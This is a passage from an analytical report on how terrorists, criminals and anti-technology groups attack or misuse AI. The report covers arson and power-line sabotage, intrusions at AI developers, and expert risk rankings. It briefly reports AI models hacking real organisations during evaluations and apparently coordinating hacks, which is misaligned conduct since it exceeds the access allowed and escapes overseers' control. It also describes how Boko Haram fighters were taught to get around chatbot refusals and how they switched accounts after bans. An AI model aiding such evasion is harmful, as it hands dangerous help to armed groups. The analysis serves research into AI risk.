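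He also faces state charges, including attempted murder, and pleaded not guilty in May. His lawyer said at the time that he had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the dangers of AI, and that a mental health crisis was to blame for his actions (Associated Press, 2026). The lawyer also accused prosecutors of turning a vandalism case into one that could bring a life sentence (Bloomberg Government, *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*). By July the defence was describing his condition as acute psychosis, and a judge had set a preliminary hearing for 19 August (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

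The document discussed "our impending extinction". The two accounts of his motive are compatible, since a man can be psychotic and also sincerely believe that AI will kill everyone. If illness was the main cause, the attack is poor evidence of a growing movement. But if he acted mainly on his beliefs, others might do the same. Many people share his fear, although hardly any of them have turned to violence.

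Police also said that gunfire struck Altman's home a few days after the firebombing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *TX man charged with attempted murder after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail* (2026). The gunfire alone does not establish a motive connected to AI.

Four days before the Molotov attack, somebody fired 13 shots into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data centre in his district. Gibson was at home but unhurt. The attacker left a note on the doorstep that read "No Data Centers". In May, the *United States and Canada Overview* (2026) from ACLED, which monitors political violence, still described the attacker as unidentified. A local politician has much less protection than the head of OpenAI, and people who object to a data centre can easily find out who voted for it.

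Both attacks required little skill and could easily have killed someone, but even a successful assassination would have left OpenAI with its models and the people who know how to build them.

### Attacks on buildings and power lines

In Europe, anarchist groups have mostly attacked property. *War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026) lists incidents since 2025, and the table includes those most closely connected to advanced technology.

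| Date | Target | Attackers' stated reason | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Power pylons serving the Adlershof technology park, near Berlin | Opposition to the technology industry | Tens of thousands of households without power for days; tens of millions of euros in damage |
| November 2025 | Building site of an AI campus at an Equinix data centre in Meudon, France | Alleged links to surveillance and to weapons used in Gaza | Arson |
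| January 2026 | Power cables in Berlin | Fossil fuels and the electricity demands of AI data centres | 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses without power |
| 7 April 2026 | Building site of a university technology centre in Pisa, Italy | Links between research and war | Incendiary devices used |
| 7 April 2026 | Electrical facilities near Bourges, France | Links between technology and war | Incendiary devices used at sites that supply arms factories |

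Only the Meudon attack was plainly directed at a facility for advanced AI. The Berlin attackers blamed AI data centres, but the power cut affected homes and ordinary businesses. Large data centres usually have backup generators and most households do not, so attacking the local grid is an ineffective way to stop AI and is likely to turn residents against the attackers.

The Vulkangruppe, the group behind the January attack, has carried out at least 13 attacks on technology infrastructure since 2011. Its most damaging attack, in 2024, stopped production for several days at Tesla's factory in Grünheide, near Berlin. Tesla put the cost at several hundred million euros. The attack indicates what a small group can do to an industrial site that depends on an exposed power supply.

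Italian police may have stopped a more violent plot. On 3 April 2026 they arrested a 26-year-old man living in Rome on suspicion of preparing acts of terrorism inspired by the Unabomber. He ran an Instagram account called Nature_Pilled, which had more than 200,000 followers, and allegedly used it to encourage attacks on major institutions and share instructions for making weapons. According to Lubrano, the man wanted to destroy modern technological society, so AI companies were probably only one of many possible targets.

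Lubrano attributes these incidents to scattered individuals and cells that have come to choose similar targets, not to a coordinated international campaign. That makes them harder to infiltrate than a single organisation but also limits what they can do. Disabling several data centres at once would require planning and information sharing that loosely connected cells avoid for their own safety.

He also expects copycats. The man accused of attacking Altman had earlier written about "Luigi'ing" technology executives, a reference to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of murdering the head of an American health insurer. Someone angry with one industry can therefore copy a well-known attack on another. Two similar cases are weak evidence of a trend, but assassins have often imitated one another.

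### Threats and lawful protest

The Soufan Center (2026), a security research organisation in New York, found a rise in direct threats against people associated with AI, officials who approve data centres and the companies that build them. The most common threat it identified online was to sabotage a planned or operating data centre. Threats are easy to post and most people who post them never act on them, so a rise in threats may be a better measure of anger than of danger. Threats still harm the people who receive them, and they can drive officials out of public life.

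*Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes threats against American local officials and arrests of residents at public meetings. These belong in different categories, because threatening to hurt a councillor is an attempt to coerce him, while police may arrest a resident for refusing to stop talking or leave the room. Such an arrest arises from a dispute about the conduct of a meeting and is not evidence of violence.

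Most opponents of data centres act through elections and legislation. After the council in Festus, a Missouri town of 12,000 people, approved a data centre, voters removed all four council members who were up for re-election. Maine's governor vetoed a bill that would have imposed the first statewide moratorium on building data centres, according to ACLED.

Some police forces have nevertheless begun to watch the critics as a group. *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026) describes a police document that showed officers scanning social media for posts against AI data centres, speech that the US Constitution protects. It is reasonable to search for threats against a named person or site, but collecting everyone's objections produces a lot of irrelevant material and gives anarchists who already believe that technology serves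 police surveillance a true example to cite. Lubrano makes a similar argument, and wants companies and governments to talk to their peaceful critics while protecting likely targets.

### How much these incidents delayed AI

The intrusions by outsiders seem to have delayed the developers very little. OpenAI fixed its part of the Hacktron problem in less than a day. It kept building models after the 2023 theft and released GPT-4 that March. Anthropic investigated the access to Mythos, but nothing suggests that this slowed its research.

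The accident at Hugging Face had a larger effect than any of them. OpenAI said it would accept slower research while it improved its controls. The blogger thezvi reports in *What Happened* that OpenAI also postponed the release of its Astra model, which had not been directly involved. A serious malicious attack might have a similar effect, since OpenAI slowed down because it chose to repair its defences, and a company would presumably do the same after a real theft.

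Physical attacks have not measurably slowed the development of frontier models. The fire at Altman's gate affected no computers. Damage to a building site can delay one facility, but the leading developers use many. Suppose a company spreads its work evenly over 20 equal data centres and an arsonist closes one for 30 days. The company loses 5% of its computing power for that period, equivalent to a day and a half of work by all 20 centres. But if the closed centre were running a large training run that the company could not move, that run might stop for the full 30 days.

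Lawful opposition has delayed far more projects than violent groups have. *Beyond Misuse* cites $98 billion of blocked or delayed projects, though this figure probably overstates the effect on AI because companies may have built some of them elsewhere.

Violence could speed up AI development by discrediting people who want to slow it down peacefully. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reports that, after the attack on Altman's home, some Silicon Valley figures accused AI critics of inspiring political violence. If politicians associated calls for regulation with violence, they might find regulation easier to reject. It is hard to tell whether this has happened, but the votes in Missouri and the bill in Maine suggest that opposition to data centres has remained politically respectable.

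### Cases that nobody has reported

Unnamed sources disclosed the 2023 intrusion, journalists disclosed the Mythos intrusion, and the people who carried out Hacktron's break-in disclosed it themselves. The developer was not the first to announce any of the three. Other intrusions have probably not become public.

Nobody knows what share of serious intrusions becomes public, so the total can't be worked out from the known cases. If one in five becomes public, three known cases would imply about 15 in total. If one in 20 does, they would imply 60. Ilia Kolochenko, a cybersecurity lawyer, told ITPro that the 2023 incident had probably happened and was probably not the only one, but this was an expert's guess.

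The known cases are probably also less malicious than the unknown ones. Security researchers publish their successes because publicity brings them customers, while a thief who wants to use or sell a model has reason to keep quiet. Copying files also leaves the originals in place, so a company with poor records might never notice the theft. Model weights could therefore have been stolen even if no thefts were publicly known.

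AI companies find more security incidents when they look for them. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly slows research after its own models secretly coordinated hacks* describes how the Hugging Face incident led other developers to review their own tests. Anthropic discovered that three Claude models had hacked real organisations during evaluations run by outside groups, and Meta disclosed that one of its models had exploited flaws in a connected service. These were accidents, but they had gone unreported until the companies had a reason to check. Some observers suspected the companies of using the disclosures to advertise how powerful their models were, so companies may exaggerate some kinds of incident for publicity while others remain secret.

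Fires and power cuts are harder to hide than intrusions, but researchers often misclassify them. Lubrano points out that no comprehensive database of anti-technology attacks exists, and that existing databases file many of them under headings such as "anarchist" or "radical environmentalist". GNET notes that most attacks on AI-related targets are minor and attract little attention, unlike the attack on Altman's home. Attackers' own statements can also lead researchers to overcount. A group that has sabotaged power lines for 15 years may add AI to its stated reasons because AI is in the news, and counting all of its attacks as attacks on AI would overstate the threat to developers.

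## Recorded use of AI by terrorists and criminals

The most detailed account of an armed group using AI comes from northeast Nigeria, where the Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich interviewed former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist insurgency. They came from both of its rival factions, JAS and Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which is aligned with Islamic State. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 people.

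Juelich held the interviews in summer 2025 and early 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates most of them to 2023 and 2024, which may instead be the period the members were describing. According to ADF Magazine, the members were mid-level commanders and technical specialists who were last involved in 2024. If so, they were mostly describing models that are now about two years old or older.

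### Boko Haram's AI units

The former members named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. They said the group used these systems before attacks to identify captured military equipment, fix weapons and improve explosive devices. They said it also asked for tactical advice during operations and asked afterwards what had gone wrong.

Both factions set up specialist AI units behind the front line. Members of these units asked the models questions, turned the answers into advice for commanders and trained other people. They also managed accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms, with help from Islamic State contacts outside Nigeria. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools and had to pass their questions up. Juelich told the news agency AFP that the factions had institutionalised AI, and that its use went well beyond a few individual commanders (eNCA's *From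 bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*). A group organised this way can keep using AI even if it loses its most skilled user.

Much of the factions' skill with AI came from abroad. Former ISWAP members described foreign operatives who visited between 2023 and 2025, brought laptops, and taught commanders how to write prompts and get around refusals. One session reportedly drew 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. Unlike Aum Shinrikyo's biologists, who could hardly ask anyone outside the cult for help, these factions belong to a network that already passes on weapons and drone skills.

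The models sometimes refused requests about weapons or attack planning. Trained members said they worked around the refusals, asked the foreign trainers for help, or moved to another account if a company blocked the first. Testing a model by asking each question once would miss this kind of persistence.

Several of the former members believed AI had made them more effective. One said the group's bombs had become more powerful. Another recalled sending 200 fighters into an attack and losing 60, and said the group had since learned with AI's help that sending only 20 sometimes made sense.

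ISWAP used AI to copy motorcycle jumps from a film so that its fighters could clear trenches. Eighteen men died in training and eight made the jump, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," one former fighter told Juelich, as quoted in Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). The deaths in training suggest that some members trusted the models too much.

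### How far the interviews can be checked

Juelich said that people talked to her partly because she had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade, according to *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), a France 24 article republished by MCAC, a Maryland security centre. In the same article, Graig Klein, an outside expert, said that the interviews fit his own research. Members of two hostile factions also gave similar accounts of training and specialist units, which makes the interviews more credible. The administrative details, such as who paid for subscriptions, are particularly credible because people have little to gain by inventing them.

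Claims about results are less reliable. The former members were recalling events from a year or more earlier, and some may have been repeating what others in the camp believed. They may also have reasons to exaggerate the armed group's abilities or play down their own part. If ADF Magazine is right that they were last involved in 2024, those who described training in 2025 must have heard about it from someone else.

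Even an accurate memory of a bigger explosion would not establish that AI made the difference. The foreign trainers presumably had expertise beyond chatbots, and the bomb-makers were gaining experience. Chat logs from seized laptops, or the companies' own account records, could confirm what members asked and what the models answered. Finding out whether the answers helped would require comparing attacks before and after the training, and preferably also comparing them with attacks by a similar group that had no such training. Juelich's study neither measures how much AI improved the group's capabilities nor claims that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible.

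The members' interviews support the claim that trained users with several accounts and outside help often got what they wanted from the chatbots, but the study did not assess whether their methods would work against the latest safeguards. Some summaries overstate these findings. *"Tell me how to make a bomb"* (2026), a review from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague, describes the research as demonstrating how easily terrorist groups can bypass all of the chatbots' guardrails.

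### Plots in which attackers consulted chatbots

ICCT has found at least eleven plots involving generative AI since the start of 2025, or about one every two months, all by terrorists or other extremists in Europe or North America. It excluded propaganda and counted cases in which AI played a role in preparing violence.

The table gives four cases from 2025 and 2026. The first two are based on statements by Las Vegas police and US federal prosecutors. The Delhi case comes from an Indian charge sheet that CSIS cites, and *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) also describes the case. ICCT reports the Montreal arrest.

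| Case | Reported use of AI | Why its effect is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle explosion outside a Las Vegas hotel, January 2025 | The attacker asked ChatGPT about explosives | He was a serving Special Forces soldier, and OpenAI described the answers as publicly available information |
| Bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, May 2025 | The bomber asked an AI chat program about explosives | He died in the blast, and an accomplice had allegedly supplied materials |
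| Car explosion near Delhi's Red Fort, November 2025 | The principal accused, who was linked to al-Qaeda, used ChatGPT and YouTube to learn about making a rocket | He had two sources, and the attack used a car |
| Alleged school plot in Montreal, August 2026 | A teenager allegedly used AI in potential planning | Police arrested him before any attack, and details remain secret |

In each of these cases, there is much better evidence that someone used AI than that it made a difference. The Las Vegas attacker probably already knew more about explosives than most people who ask a chatbot about them. To tell whether the chatbot made a difference in Delhi, investigators would have to know which lessons came from it and which from the videos, and whether either set was used to build the device that exploded.

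Part of the count may reflect how common chatbots have become. Suppose the police uncover 22 plots, and half of all people of the plotters' age ask a chatbot for help with most things. About eleven of the plots would then involve AI even if AI had made no difference to any of them. Chatbots also leave written records, which investigators can find more easily than advice from a friend. But the police may never recover a careful plotter's conversations, and in some cases they may not think to look.

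Court records should eventually make it clearer how plotters have used AI. *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026), a reprint of an article from the German broadcaster DW, reports that security agencies rarely explain this, but that chat logs have appeared in court filings. Unlike a statement that a suspect "used AI", a log would show whether the model refused, whether its answer was correct, and whether the user came back with a practical problem after trying something.

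Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service MI5, said in his annual speech on 13 October 2026 that the agency had caught potential attackers using AI to try to improve their reconnaissance and methods, according to Al-Monitor's *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026). This is good evidence of intent, because MI5 can read suspects' devices, but it does not show whether AI improved either. McCallum's greatest concern about misuse was that terrorists might develop biological weapons or create new pathogens, which was a judgement about what could happen rather than something MI5 had found.

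The head of MI5 also announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre, which will draw on several bodies to "separate the bluster from the realities" (Khanna (2026), in *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head*). Even rough totals from the centre of how often AI helped plotters and how often it misled them would be more informative than another list of plots.

### What developers report about criminals

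Criminal cases provide better evidence that AI can supply skills a person lacks. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a seller of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. He offered several versions on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic concluded that he depended on Claude and could not have built or repaired the essential parts without it. This claim of uplift is based on seeing only part of his work, and he might have found another model or hired a programmer.

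In a second case, someone used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and threatened to publish it. Some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. The attacker used the tool to help break into networks, choose which files to steal and write the demands. One person seems to have done work that a team could have done without AI.

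OpenAI's assessment was more reassuring. *Disrupting Malicious Uses of AI* (October 2025) reported that the company had acted against more than 40 networks since February 2024, and that they were mostly using its models to do familiar things faster. The two companies' findings are compatible, because AI can help beginners carry out attacks that professionals already know how to do, even if it creates no new kinds of attack.

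Developers can also sometimes tell when AI made little difference. In October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns. According to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (October 2026), the Iranian operators got nearly 100 articles published or republished under fake journalists' names, but their AI-written comments on social media appeared to attract little attention. These campaigns served states' interests, but criminals and terrorists who post large amounts of machine-written text online also have to get people to read it.

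An AI company's threat reports include only the cases it chooses to publish, and it has an interest in appearing vigilant. The company knows what a user asked for but often doesn't know what happened next, unless a victim comes forward or the user tells the model. The number of cases in successive reports is therefore a poor guide to whether crime is rising.

### The rise in cyberattacks in autumn 2026

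On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) reports that the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The NCSC found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

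AI can help criminals a great deal by making existing methods cheaper, even if it gives them no new ones. Suppose an attempted break-in costs a criminal $100 and works 1% of the time. With $10,000 he can make 100 attempts and expect one success. If AI cuts the cost of an attempt to $10, he can make 1,000 attempts and expect ten successes at the same success rate. Terrorists benefit much less from cheaper attempts, since someone planning a bombing usually gets only one and risks his life or freedom on it.

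Reported data breaches have surged in Japan, though the share due to AI is still uncertain. The country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). That is about 52 a day against fewer than seven, a nearly eightfold increase. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI. But 16 days is a short period, and a single flaw in widely used software, or one compromised supplier, can lead hundreds of companies to report at once.

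On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October (Newsweek, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*, December 2026). The timing fits the British and Japanese evidence, but not all of the rise can be attributed to criminals. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports the NCSC chief executive's view that hostile states were responsible for three quarters of such attacks, which would leave non-state actors responsible for at most a quarter of them in Britain.

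The NCSC had forecast that by 2028 attackers would probably use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across critical infrastructure. The autumn attacks look like the start of this, two years early, though a rise in persistent attacks does not yet amount to widespread damage to power or water supplies.

### What companies can see

When someone uses a model through a company's website, the company can examine the requests, the answers, the payment details and the pattern of use over time. The systems that Juelich's interviewees named were all used this way, except possibly DeepSeek's, because that company also publishes the weights of its main models, which lets people run them privately. The companies therefore had at least a chance to notice Boko Haram's questions.

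An AI company that notices a potentially dangerous user must also decide whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user in June 2025 over violent conversations and considered telling the police, but decided that the conversations did not indicate an imminent enough threat. In February 2026 the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and the Wall Street Journal then reported OpenAI's earlier decision. Reporting every violent conversation would overwhelm the police with reports about people such as novelists and angry teenagers, but a higher threshold will sometimes exclude a real attacker.

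Users can also make themselves harder to recognise. A group that spreads its questions over several accounts gives each company only fragments of a plan, and no company routinely sees what the same people asked its competitors. Illicitly resold access makes users even harder to identify, because the company may know the reseller's account but not who is using it. If the company closes the account, the reseller's customers can buy access elsewhere.

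None of this monitoring works for the locally hosted models that GNET warns about. On 26 May 2026, CSIS counted 368,944 text-generating models on Hugging Face that anyone could download. Many are small or are slight variations on one another, so a plotter has far fewer dangerous models to choose from than the count suggests, but needs only one that is good enough.

Juelich's interviews suggest that organised groups had not yet moved to private models on a large scale, though some were available. Hosted models were probably better, and needed only a phone or laptop and a subscription. If companies get much better at catching such users, more users will have a reason to switch to private models, and the companies' reports could then show a fall in misuse when the actual amount hadn't changed. Police would still have other evidence, including purchases, movements, informants and any computers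 they seized.

### Whether AI has changed terrorism

In their CSIS brief, Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian expect AI to have small, cumulative effects and think it is "unlikely to transform terrorism overnight." They argue that guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of attacks in the past decade because these weapons are cheap and dependable. A group that experiments with something new may waste scarce money, attract the police or kill its own members, as in the case of ISWAP's motorcyclists.

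Byman and Subrahmanian also argue that information is seldom the main obstacle for attackers. Untrained attackers often fail because of stress, inexperience or bad logistics, which a chatbot can't fix. AI might help them plan, but it can't provide trusted accomplices or experience under fire. Byman and Subrahmanian expect a modest increase in the competence of low-level attackers, and larger effects on propaganda, fraud and recruitment. They are cautious even about these larger effects, since most people who see extremist material reject it, however well it is translated or illustrated.

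Juelich's findings conflict with part of this view. She thinks analysts have underestimated how quickly and thoroughly armed groups are adopting AI. Two factions have dedicated units, foreign trainers and rules of access, so it is hard to describe their use of AI as opportunistic dabbling. But her evidence is mostly about adoption, while the CSIS argument is mostly about effect, and an organisation can reorganise itself around a tool that helps it only a little.

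Even a little help from AI could enable Boko Haram to kill many more people. If a group carries out 200 attacks a year that kill five people each, a 10% improvement means 100 more deaths a year. The same improvement would add almost nothing to the expected death toll of a single plotter who will probably fail. Byman and Subrahmanian note that small gains matter where a capable group is already attacking often. Both sides of the disagreement about whether AI has "transformed" terrorism would consider such an increase in deaths serious, though the disagreement can obscure this.

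*In Their Eyes* (Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41 official reports from security services in 23 EU countries and also found that the threat had persisted without fundamentally changing, with assessments broadly stable from the previous year. This is evidence against claims of a sudden surge up to that point. However, most of the reports were published in 2025, before today's more capable models, and the overall threat could have remained stable because better policing offset a gain for attackers.

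Previous technologies changed terrorism mostly by changing how terrorists communicated and organised. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* notes that television let terrorists show their attacks to people at home, and that digital technology from the 1990s allowed loose networks to replace closely knit organisations and reach the whole world. Broekaert and Clarke acknowledge that extremists built entire recruitment pipelines on social media before the platforms had teams to remove them. But they object to the assumption that any new tactics a technology makes possible must be revolutionary or lead to mass violence.

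Given that precedent, an assessment that counts only bombs and plots could miss the larger change. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5's Warning on a 'New Era' of Security Threats* (2026), Farah Pandith and Ezra Hess complain that McCallum's speech dealt only superficially with the threat from algorithmic echo chambers. Byman and Subrahmanian worry about chatbots that act as a recruiter or confidant, answering an isolated person's doubts for months. Such influence is even harder to measure than help with a weapon, because the people most drawn to an extremist chatbot may already have been moving toward violence.

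The risk also depends on the kind of actor. Byman and Subrahmanian note that even Islamic State has supporters it would not want to kill, which limits its interest in a weapon that spreads out of control. They consider cults and nihilists a bigger danger because they may want society to collapse and have no supporters to lose. VOX-Pol's *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (2026) accordingly compares how four categories of threat actor use AI instead of treating them all as terrorists. Some of Juelich's interviewees said that Boko Haram had considered mass-casualty weapons, although its use of AI remained conventional. A nihilist with the same AI subscriptions would have fewer reasons to limit himself to conventional uses, but would lack Boko Haram's camps, money and trainers.

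## Expert judgements comparing non-state actors with states and companies

No experiment or count of incidents measures a cult, an intelligence agency and an AI company on the same scale, so comparing them requires judgement. The few researchers who have tried compared different things, which means a ranking from one study doesn't apply to another.

### Who is most likely to corrupt a model

Banerjee and Aarne consider four kinds of actor that might tamper with a frontier model: states, insiders, terrorist organisations, and AI systems that have developed their own goals. They compare each actor's motive, skill, resources, access, and the consequences it would face if caught. They rank states first because states have large budgets, undisclosed software flaws to exploit, and a record of similar operations. These include Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, and Triton, which attacked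 industrial control systems. They rate insiders and terrorists as moderately likely to try, and think criminals have too little to gain.

Banerjee and Aarne give no probabilities, so it is unclear how far ahead of the others they rank states. The ranking also depends on the kind of tampering. At the level AI had reached when they wrote, they thought a state was unlikely to try to make American models less capable, because the United States and China were not in an urgent race to AGI and weapons development did not yet depend on AI. They expected this to change. A state that wants an American model to serve it secretly has a reason to act sooner. For example, if North Korea learned that US agencies relied on AI agents, it would have a strong incentive to plant a backdoor in those agents.

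AI hacking tools could narrow the gap between states and smaller groups. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that many moderately skilled attackers might together pose a threat that once required a state's resources. If a state has a 30% chance of corrupting a model, and 100 small groups each have an independent 0.5% chance, the chance that at least one of the groups succeeds is 39%.

A ranking of actors by misuse risk would probably look different. A government gains little from tricking a commercial chatbot because it can train or buy a model without safeguards, while a small group may have no other source of expert help.

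### Attempts, success and severity

Kempkey and colleagues compare types of war instead of types of actor. Most research on AI and war concerns great powers. They ask whether all other wars, including civil wars, proxy wars and fighting that involves armed groups, might matter nearly as much as a source of catastrophe. Part of their answer concerns terrorism, which they model with a standard formula:

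expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

The attempt rate is how often non-state actors try to carry out a catastrophic attack, the success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, and severity is the harm a successful attack does.

The same formula shows why people who agree on most of the facts can disagree about how dangerous non-state actors are. Suppose ordinary terrorists make 20 attempts in a decade, a quarter succeed, and each success kills 40 people. The expected toll is 200 deaths. Suppose also that somebody tries to cause a global pandemic once a century, with a 1% chance of success, and that a success would kill 10 million people. That adds 0.1 × 0.01 × 10,000,000, or 10,000 expected deaths per decade. Nearly all the expected harm then comes from an attack that will probably never succeed, and nobody can measure how often it would be tried, how likely it is to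 succeed, or how many people it would kill.

Kempkey and colleagues judge whether wars, combined with better AI, would raise each term, but don't give the terms numerical values. They express their confidence using British intelligence analysts' scale, where "unlikely" means 25% to 35%, "realistic possibility" 40% to 50%, "likely" 55% to 75% and "highly likely" 80% to 90%.

| Route | Would attempts rise? | Would the success rate rise? | Would severity rise? | Confidence in the assessment |
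|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters learn skills in war zones | Unlikely | Likely; highly likely as AI advances | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI helps people plan attacks | Likely | Likely | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI helps groups coordinate | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Lowest |

These judgements are about the direction of change, not its size, so a "highly likely" rise in the success rate could be from 1% to 1.1%. The ratings are also based on the assumption that armed groups will get capable AI, and Kempkey and colleagues do not forecast when.

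The severity column has the least support, because AI does not remove the physical obstacles and many armed groups depend on local people whom mass killing would alienate. Kempkey and colleagues cite Global Terrorism Index figures showing that about nine in ten terrorist attacks and 98% of terrorism deaths occur in countries in conflict. These figures are strong evidence that war and ordinary terrorism occur together, but weaker evidence about attacks that could kill millions.

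They set out to test the assumption that smaller wars matter much less than great-power war, against the alternative that the two are within a factor of ten in importance. They found the assumption poorly supported, both for terrorism and for the chance that a small war grows into a large one. But they did not estimate the risk of great-power war, so they give no ratio. Evidence that several risks are rising doesn't show whether one is more than ten times as large as another. Their conclusion that the subject deserves more research is reasonable, but it doesn't show that armed groups are nearly as dangerous as great powers.

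### What 272 experts feared most

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a much broader survey of expert opinion on AI risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. In late 2025, 272 experts went through three rounds covering 24 risks. They rated the severity of risks within their own expertise and estimated the chance of a catastrophe by late 2030. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as a global collapse of democracy.

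Saeri and colleagues asked for each estimate twice, once assuming governments and companies carry on as they are and once assuming they take practical, cost-effective precautions. The table gives the results for five of the risks.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, current practices | Chance with practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
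| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing the wrong goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive racing | 16.6% | 7% |

The "weapons and cyberattacks" category is the closest to malicious use, but it covers a government's autonomous weapons as well as a terrorist's pathogen. The 21% is therefore an upper limit on what these experts would assign to non-state actors within that category, and their real figure could be far lower. Some malicious use also falls under "dangerous capabilities", so the two categories overlap and their percentages cannot be added together.

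The order of the risks is also uncertain, because the 95% confidence intervals for weapons and cyberattacks (15.1% to 27.5%) and centralisation of power (12.1% to 24.8%) overlap. When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks and 23.5% included centralisation of power, a difference of about nine people if all 272 answered.

An average can also hide disagreement. If four-fifths of a panel say 10% and the rest say 65%, the average is 21%, a figure nobody on the panel believes. The survey's threshold for a catastrophe matters too, because $100 billion in losses is much easier to reach than a million deaths. The White House put the damage from NotPetya, malware that Russian military intelligence released in 2017, at about $10 billion. An incident ten times as costly would count as a catastrophe in the survey even if nobody died.

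Earlier forecasting tournaments, cited by Saeri and colleagues, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%. They counted an event as a catastrophe only if it killed at least 800 million people. A stricter definition should produce lower estimates, but it is impossible to tell how much of the gap is due to the definition rather than to who answered.

### Forecasts of particular attacks

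The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed biology and biosecurity experts for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). The median expert gave a 0.3% annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, which OpenAI's o3 model had already done by the time the institute published. With safeguards on models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, the estimate fell to 0.4%.

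An annual risk of 1.5% comes to about 7% over five years. This is the most useful estimate available of how much AI might add to the danger, because the experts considered the same disaster with and without the AI capability. But "human-caused" includes laboratory accidents and attacks by states, so the estimate does not isolate the risk from non-state actors. The experts were also guessing about an event with almost no precedent.

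A 2021 United Nations survey, which Kempkey and colleagues cite, asked specifically about terrorists. Of 27 experts from government, industry, universities and international organisations, 44% thought it very likely that terrorists would use AI maliciously and 56% thought it somewhat likely. Plots and interviews from recent years confirm that they were right. But it was easy to predict that terrorists would use AI at all, and the prediction did not indicate how many people they would harm.

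Experts are especially likely to misjudge disasters that nobody has yet imagined. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the main weakness of current risk analysis is an incomplete list of possible catastrophes, since nobody can assign a probability to an event that isn't on the list. It also warns of the "Lucretius problem", the habit of expecting future risks to resemble past ones. For example, an expert who has studied only failed cults may underestimate a competent one.

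One remedy is a pre-mortem, in which analysts assume that a disaster has happened and work out how. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 2026), by Stephen Casper, Antonia Juelich and others, examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to an attack. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack may occur. These predictions improve on verbal warnings because an actual attack could prove them wrong. But they concern how an attack would unfold, so they cannot be used to estimate how likely one is, and they may go untested for years. The emphasis on mistakes also blurs the comparison between actors, since a terrorist attack that depended on a company's carelessness is partly a risk from non-state actors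 and partly a risk from companies.

Officials have misjudged the relative threat from states and non-state actors before. According to an article from the Combating Terrorism Center, senior members of the Bush administration were so preoccupied with hostile states such as Iraq in 2001 that they discounted al-Qaeda. Immediately after the September 11 attacks, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld and others still pushed for strikes on Iraq. The officials were right that Iraq was more capable, since it had far more resources than al-Qaeda, but they gave too little weight to al-Qaeda's willingness to attack the United States directly.

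### The three kinds of actor side by side

The table compares non-state actors with states and AI companies on six points. The entries are judgements based on the sources, and individual actors vary widely.

| | Malicious non-state actors | States | AI companies and their leaders |
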